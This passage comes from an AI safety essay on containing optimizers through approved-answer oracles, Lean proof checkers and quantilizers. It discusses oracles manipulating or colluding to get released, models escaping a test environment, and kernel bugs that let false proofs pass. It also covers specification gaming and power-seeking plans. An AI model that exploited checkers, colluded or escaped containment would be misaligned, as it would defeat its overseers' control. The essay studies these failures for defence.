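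The lodger with twenty readings controls how the money is spent and what can be learned from it. The rooms stay at the same temperature, so this is still selection with respect to w, and the search now includes a controller that acts only on the search. But a controller that aims to find a good option quickly would benefit from more computing power, more evaluations or a look at the answers. A search algorithm that only picks the next point on a list can't get these. An agent with a command line might, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped their test environment. Whether the controller keeps acting only on the search depends on what it can reach, and so on how well engineers have isolated it.

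### Searching the map or the territory

John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) proposes a different distinction, between searching through things themselves (the territory) and searching through a description of them (the map). Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that is no heavier than a reference weight. They could use a balance to compare each rock with the reference weight and then with the best rock so far. Or they could weigh every rock first, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, and make the same comparisons there. The algorithm is the same, but the first search runs on the rocks and the second on their recorded weights.

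A map takes effort to make, but people can reuse it for other questions, such as which rocks add up to a given weight. It also adds sources of error, since the scale may drift, the spreadsheet may contain mistakes, and someone still has to find the right rock at the end. Searching the territory relies only on the balance. Wentworth thinks the distinction between map and territory is usually a better fit for what people mean when they contrast selection with control, because the possibilities that didn't happen exist only in a model.

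The two distinctions don't coincide, which matters for safety. Evolution selects in the territory because it tests real organisms. So does a test suite that runs programs, or a lodger who walks from room to room. In such searches, scoring an option can change w. A row in a spreadsheet cannot heat a thermometer, although it can accurately record a reading that someone took above a heater. A planner also searches a map, and errors in the map matter once someone carries out the winning plan.

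Several readers thought the difference was one of degree. Someone looking for a place may follow a phone map most of the way, then start looking around and keep checking both the map and the surroundings. One reader observed that most optimization alternates between model and world, and that Wentworth had neglected the resources each sample requires. Another pointed out that a map is a physical thing in the territory. This matters in practice for software because a simulated test environment is a map that runs on a real computer, and a program inside it may find a way to affect that computer.

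Demski makes a related point about controllers that contain a search, such as a robot that plans. One can judge the search by how well it finds high-valued options within its model, or the whole robot by what happens when it moves. A robot with an excellent search and a bad model will reliably choose plans that fail, and improving the search will not help. The two judgements would therefore remain different even in a system that thoroughly mixed selection and control.

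This supports Demski's suggestion that selection and control are kinds of analysis more than kinds of object. Researchers view a selection process from the outside when they ask how well a trained network will do on new data. In that view, the process has produced one output and gets one chance with it, much like a missile. Researchers use decision theory to view a controller from the inside, which turns its problem into a choice among listed options. If Demski is right, no level of capability turns selection into control, because both descriptions were available from the start. Greater capability instead makes the outside view matter more, since a single chosen output can do more after the choice. The paperclip script is a clever reply when judged as one answer among many, and the builder's only reason for not running it is what it would do next.

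## Limiting what can be chosen and how hard

If a single output can have large effects once chosen, a developer may want to permit only outputs whose possible effects are small, or to make the system favour high scores less strongly. Low-bandwidth oracles, proof checkers and quantilizers take these approaches, and each sacrifices some usefulness.

### An approved list

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose the low-bandwidth oracle as an alternative to their counterfactual oracle. The operators write a list of permitted answers and leave out any that might lead people to release the oracle. The oracle cannot give an answer that isn't on the list, even one that might earn it more reward. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

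A choice from a list of |L| answers carries at most log₂|L| bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and an answer from a list of 32 carries at most five. People can read 32 answers in advance and think about what each would lead them to do. They cannot do this for free text, since there are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 letters and spaces. For general messages, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating how short a dangerous message could be and permitting only shorter ones. An answer that carries few bits can still have large consequences. "Yes" is harmless in reply to a question about tomorrow's rain, but not in reply to "Should we release you?", so the operators have to approve each answer together with its question.

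People always read these answers before the oracle earns its reward, unlike those of a counterfactual oracle. Suppose L is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week. If the chosen company ranks r-th, the reward is (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. But investors read the answer and may push up the price of the chosen company's shares.

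Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend "top answer preserving" questions, where the answer that would have scored best if the oracle had given a blank reply still scores best when it replies. Suppose that without a forecast, share A would rise by 5% in a week and share B by 1%. If a recommendation adds two percentage points to either share, naming B is a mistake, because A still beats it by 5% to 3%. Now suppose B is so thinly traded that a recommendation adds 15 points to it. Naming B then makes B the best performer by 11 points, while naming A makes A the best by only 6. Since prices also move by chance, the larger margin makes B the safer answer for the oracle, even though B outperforms A only because announcing it changes w, the state of the world. The approved list does not prevent this, because "B" looks like an ordinary answer.

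The oracle's reward also has to be limited to one episode, which covers a single answer and its outcome. If the oracle collected reward over many questions, it might give a series of answers that are safe individually but add up to a dangerous message.

The same thing can happen with two oracles. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle has only 32 permitted messages, but together they can form 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, which nobody has approved. Half of a dangerous message may be harmless on its own. If the operators can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, the oracles gain nothing by cooperating. If they can judge the halves only together, both oracles might get more reward by jointly sending a message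 that leads people to release them.

The drawback is that people have to think of every answer beforehand. A list that carries 20 bits has more than a million entries. Such an oracle could choose among known research projects but not propose a new one. Judging its choice can also be expensive. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the recommended project and one picked at random, and rewarding the oracle for the difference.

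### A long answer and a one-bit verdict

A proof checker removes the need for a list, but only for questions that people can state formally. The operators write the statement in a language such as Lean, and the generator writes a proof of any length. The kernel, the part of the checker that applies the rules of logic, then accepts or rejects the proof, a verdict that SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as binary. If people see only the verdict, they receive one bit, even if the proof runs to millions of lines. All accepted proofs also score the same, so searching past the first one cannot raise the score.

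This arrangement fits one condition of Yudkowsky's 2021 exception for machine-readable proofs, which was that the AI would not need to explain its theorems to people. To explain mathematics well, an AI has to model how people become convinced, which is unnecessary if its proofs only have to pass a proof checker's kernel.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a recent test of how long a proof stays unread. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that for many optimization problems it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods give, meaning that no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. OpenAI released the proof, with a Lean version, on 6 October 2026. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) counts it among 372 major results released that day and reports that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs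 yet.

The results without a Lean version show what having one adds. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) marks which results have a Lean version and quotes the repository's warning that some of the others "could have issues". According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and corrected 14 others because of sign errors.

People began reading the Unique Games proof at once. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and called its central construction "some alien craziness". Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component was supposed to guarantee, and Astra pieced together an answer from claims scattered through the paper. The kernel had checked the theorem but not Astra's explanation. Once people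 read a proof or ask for an explanation, the AI can influence them through far more than one bit of information.

A proof can affect people even before they see it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat the Machines* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone because of rumours about OpenAI's proof. Huxiu dates the rumour to 11 September and their 95-page preprint to 14 September, three weeks before the release. The rumour changed what they did, but this was a side effect that had no bearing on whether the kernel accepted the proof.

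Applying a true theorem can also do harm. SiliconANGLE describes an earlier group of ten results from OpenAI, one of which bears on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A kernel can confirm that an attack on an encryption scheme works, but it can't determine whether anyone should publish the attack. If people choose the statements to be proved, they can at least avoid asking for such attacks. An AI that also chooses which theorems to prove is again choosing among open-ended options, and the kernel does not check that choice.

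### When the checker is wrong

A kernel can correctly check a proof of the wrong statement. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. Someone who forgets this convention and asks for two different numbers whose difference is 0 has turned an impossible problem into an easy one. This is the same problem as the weak test in the sorting example. SiliconANGLE notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem.

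The kernel can also have bugs, and two came to light within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes (Lean 2026), a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could make the kernel accept any theorem. Such programs could already get bad proofs accepted in cruder ways. The recommended procedure for checking proofs from untrusted sources, which uses a tool called comparator, was not vulnerable.

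The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparently complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof relied on an error in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. According to a post-mortem excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and the developers released a fix an hour after the report. Lean (2026) acknowledges that this bug worked even against comparator.

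An independent checker called nanoda also accepted the disproof, though it did not have the same bug. Kumar had shown that one proof could exploit a bug in Lean and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports both failures and adds that people have found such bugs in many other proof assistants. A second checker still helps because an exploit has to get past both, but errors remain possible.

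Both discoveries involved people, so they are not evidence that a model will attack a checker when asked only for a proof. They do show that AI can help find working exploits. The danger is greatest when the statement is false, because every accepted proof is then an exploit, however rarely the generator writes one. Nobody knows in advance whether an open conjecture is false.

The bugs also differ in what they do to w. The first required a program to run beside the kernel, and passing the proof to a checker as plain data prevents that. The Collatz disproof needed no such program. The kernel's code stayed the same but returned the wrong verdict on a strange input, so this was a fault in S(x, w₀), not tampering. According to Lean, a later release fixed several bugs, some of which could survive export to a plain data file, so a proof passed as plain data can still be false.

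### Choosing at random from the top

Most tasks have neither a short list of acceptable answers nor a formal definition of success. For these, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It starts from a trusted distribution D over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the best ones until their combined probability under D is q, and picks one of them at random. With q = 1, it imitates D. As q approaches zero, it becomes a search for the highest-scoring action that has nonzero probability under D.

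The guarantee follows from how the probabilities are rescaled. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under D, so the quantilizer has to divide each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. An action on the boundary may get less than this, and all lower-scoring actions get zero. For every action a, therefore,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let c(a) be the harm that a does, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

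E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q

If a person acting normally would cause a disaster with probability 0.0001, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one with probability at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. It reaches this limit if all the disastrous actions are in the top 1%. A maximizer given the same scores might cause the disaster every time. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to know which actions are disastrous or why they score well, so it covers tampering as well as ordinary errors.

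Best-of-100 sampling also multiplies probabilities by at most 100. The quantilizer's choice is on average at the 99.5th percentile of D's scores, compared with about the 99th for best-of-100, and Taylor proved that no method with the same limit achieves a higher expected score than the quantilizer. The low-bandwidth oracle is closely related, since choosing one of 32 answers drawn at random from D carries five bits and multiplies any answer's probability by at most 32, as a quantilizer with q = 1/32 does.

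*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows why it matters that harm is never negative. Suppose 1% of a person's actions each do 99 units of hidden damage, and the rest each do one unit of hidden good. The average is zero, so D looks harmless. But if the damaging actions have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does 99 units of damage every time. Carey proves that only exact imitation has any guarantee when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad. If they can be arbitrarily good but only limitedly bad, either imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee than quantilization.

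Carey also tested the method on three simple video games with misleading scores. In one, a pinball program could collect points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Programs that learned to maximize the misleading score exploited it in all three games. The quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring human attempts, did better than these programs by the intended standard. They clearly beat plain imitation only in a hopping game, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game to which the theoretical guarantee applied. With so few games and imperfect copies of the human play, these results support quantilization over maximizing a bad score but give little reason to prefer it to imitation.

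### When the baseline is not safe

The bound gives no protection if the baseline's probability of disaster is q or higher. If that probability is 5% and q = 0.01, the bound on the quantilizer's probability of disaster is 500%, and every one of its choices may be disastrous. This is a particular problem when D is a capable language model rather than a record of what people do, because such a model may produce effective harmful plans far more often than a person would.

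In its summary, MIRI says that a quantilizer will avoid handing its task to a maximizer if delegation is bizarre under the base distribution D. That was a natural assumption in 2015, but current coding models routinely write and launch agents, so delegation is no longer bizarre if D comes from such a model.

The baseline can also change in response to the selection rule. A discussion under *When to use quantilization* considers hiring a teacher at random from those whose pupils' test scores exceed some threshold. This works well if only a limited share of the high scores comes from teaching to the test. But one participant points out that all the teachers might exploit the measure as far as they can, in which case choosing at random from the top group offers no protection.

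Even a safe baseline may not contain ordinary options that are good enough. In the earlier example, one in 10,000 of the generator's plans was a harmful bid for power that worked one time in ten, while ordinary plans worked once in a million. With q = 0.01 and accurate estimates of success, 1% of the chosen plans are harmful. The chosen plan achieves the goal about 0.1% of the time, and it is almost always a harmful plan when it does. Lowering q to 0.0001 makes success a hundred times as likely, but every chosen plan is then harmful. *When to use quantilization* therefore recommends the method for tasks where doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator is enough.

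Repetition also weakens the guarantee, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps in a row, and a person would take each with probability 1%. The person completes the sequence with probability 10⁻²⁰. If each step is also in the top 1% by score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes all ten every time. Each step is still at most 100 times as likely as it would be for the person, but the whole sequence can be up to 100¹⁰ times as likely. Quantilizing once over complete sequences would restore the original guarantee, but the system would have to be able to plan all ten steps in advance.

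### What each design removes

In S(x, w(x)), an option x can gain by what it is or by what it does to w. The designs intervene at different points:

| Design | Options that can win | Can x change w before it is scored? | Can using x change w? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Those on the approved list | Yes, because people act on the answer first | Yes |
| Proof checker | Any text the kernel accepts | No, if the kernel receives only data | Yes, once people read or apply the proof |
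| Quantilizer | Those in the baseline's top fraction q | Yes, if scoring involves running or reading x | Yes |

Only the proof checker removes the dependence of w on x from the score. The approved list keeps that dependence but allows fewer values of x, and a top-answer-preserving question ensures that the dependence does not change which value scores highest. A quantilizer limits how much more probable a high score can make an option, whether or not the score is legitimate, but it changes neither x nor w.

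The quantilizer's limit also covers only the action it finally picks. Suppose the actions are programs, and a developer runs 10,000 of them to find the top 1%. If each has a 0.0001 chance of damaging the test machine when it runs, the developer should expect about one to do so before the quantilizer chooses anything, and therefore still needs a sandbox.
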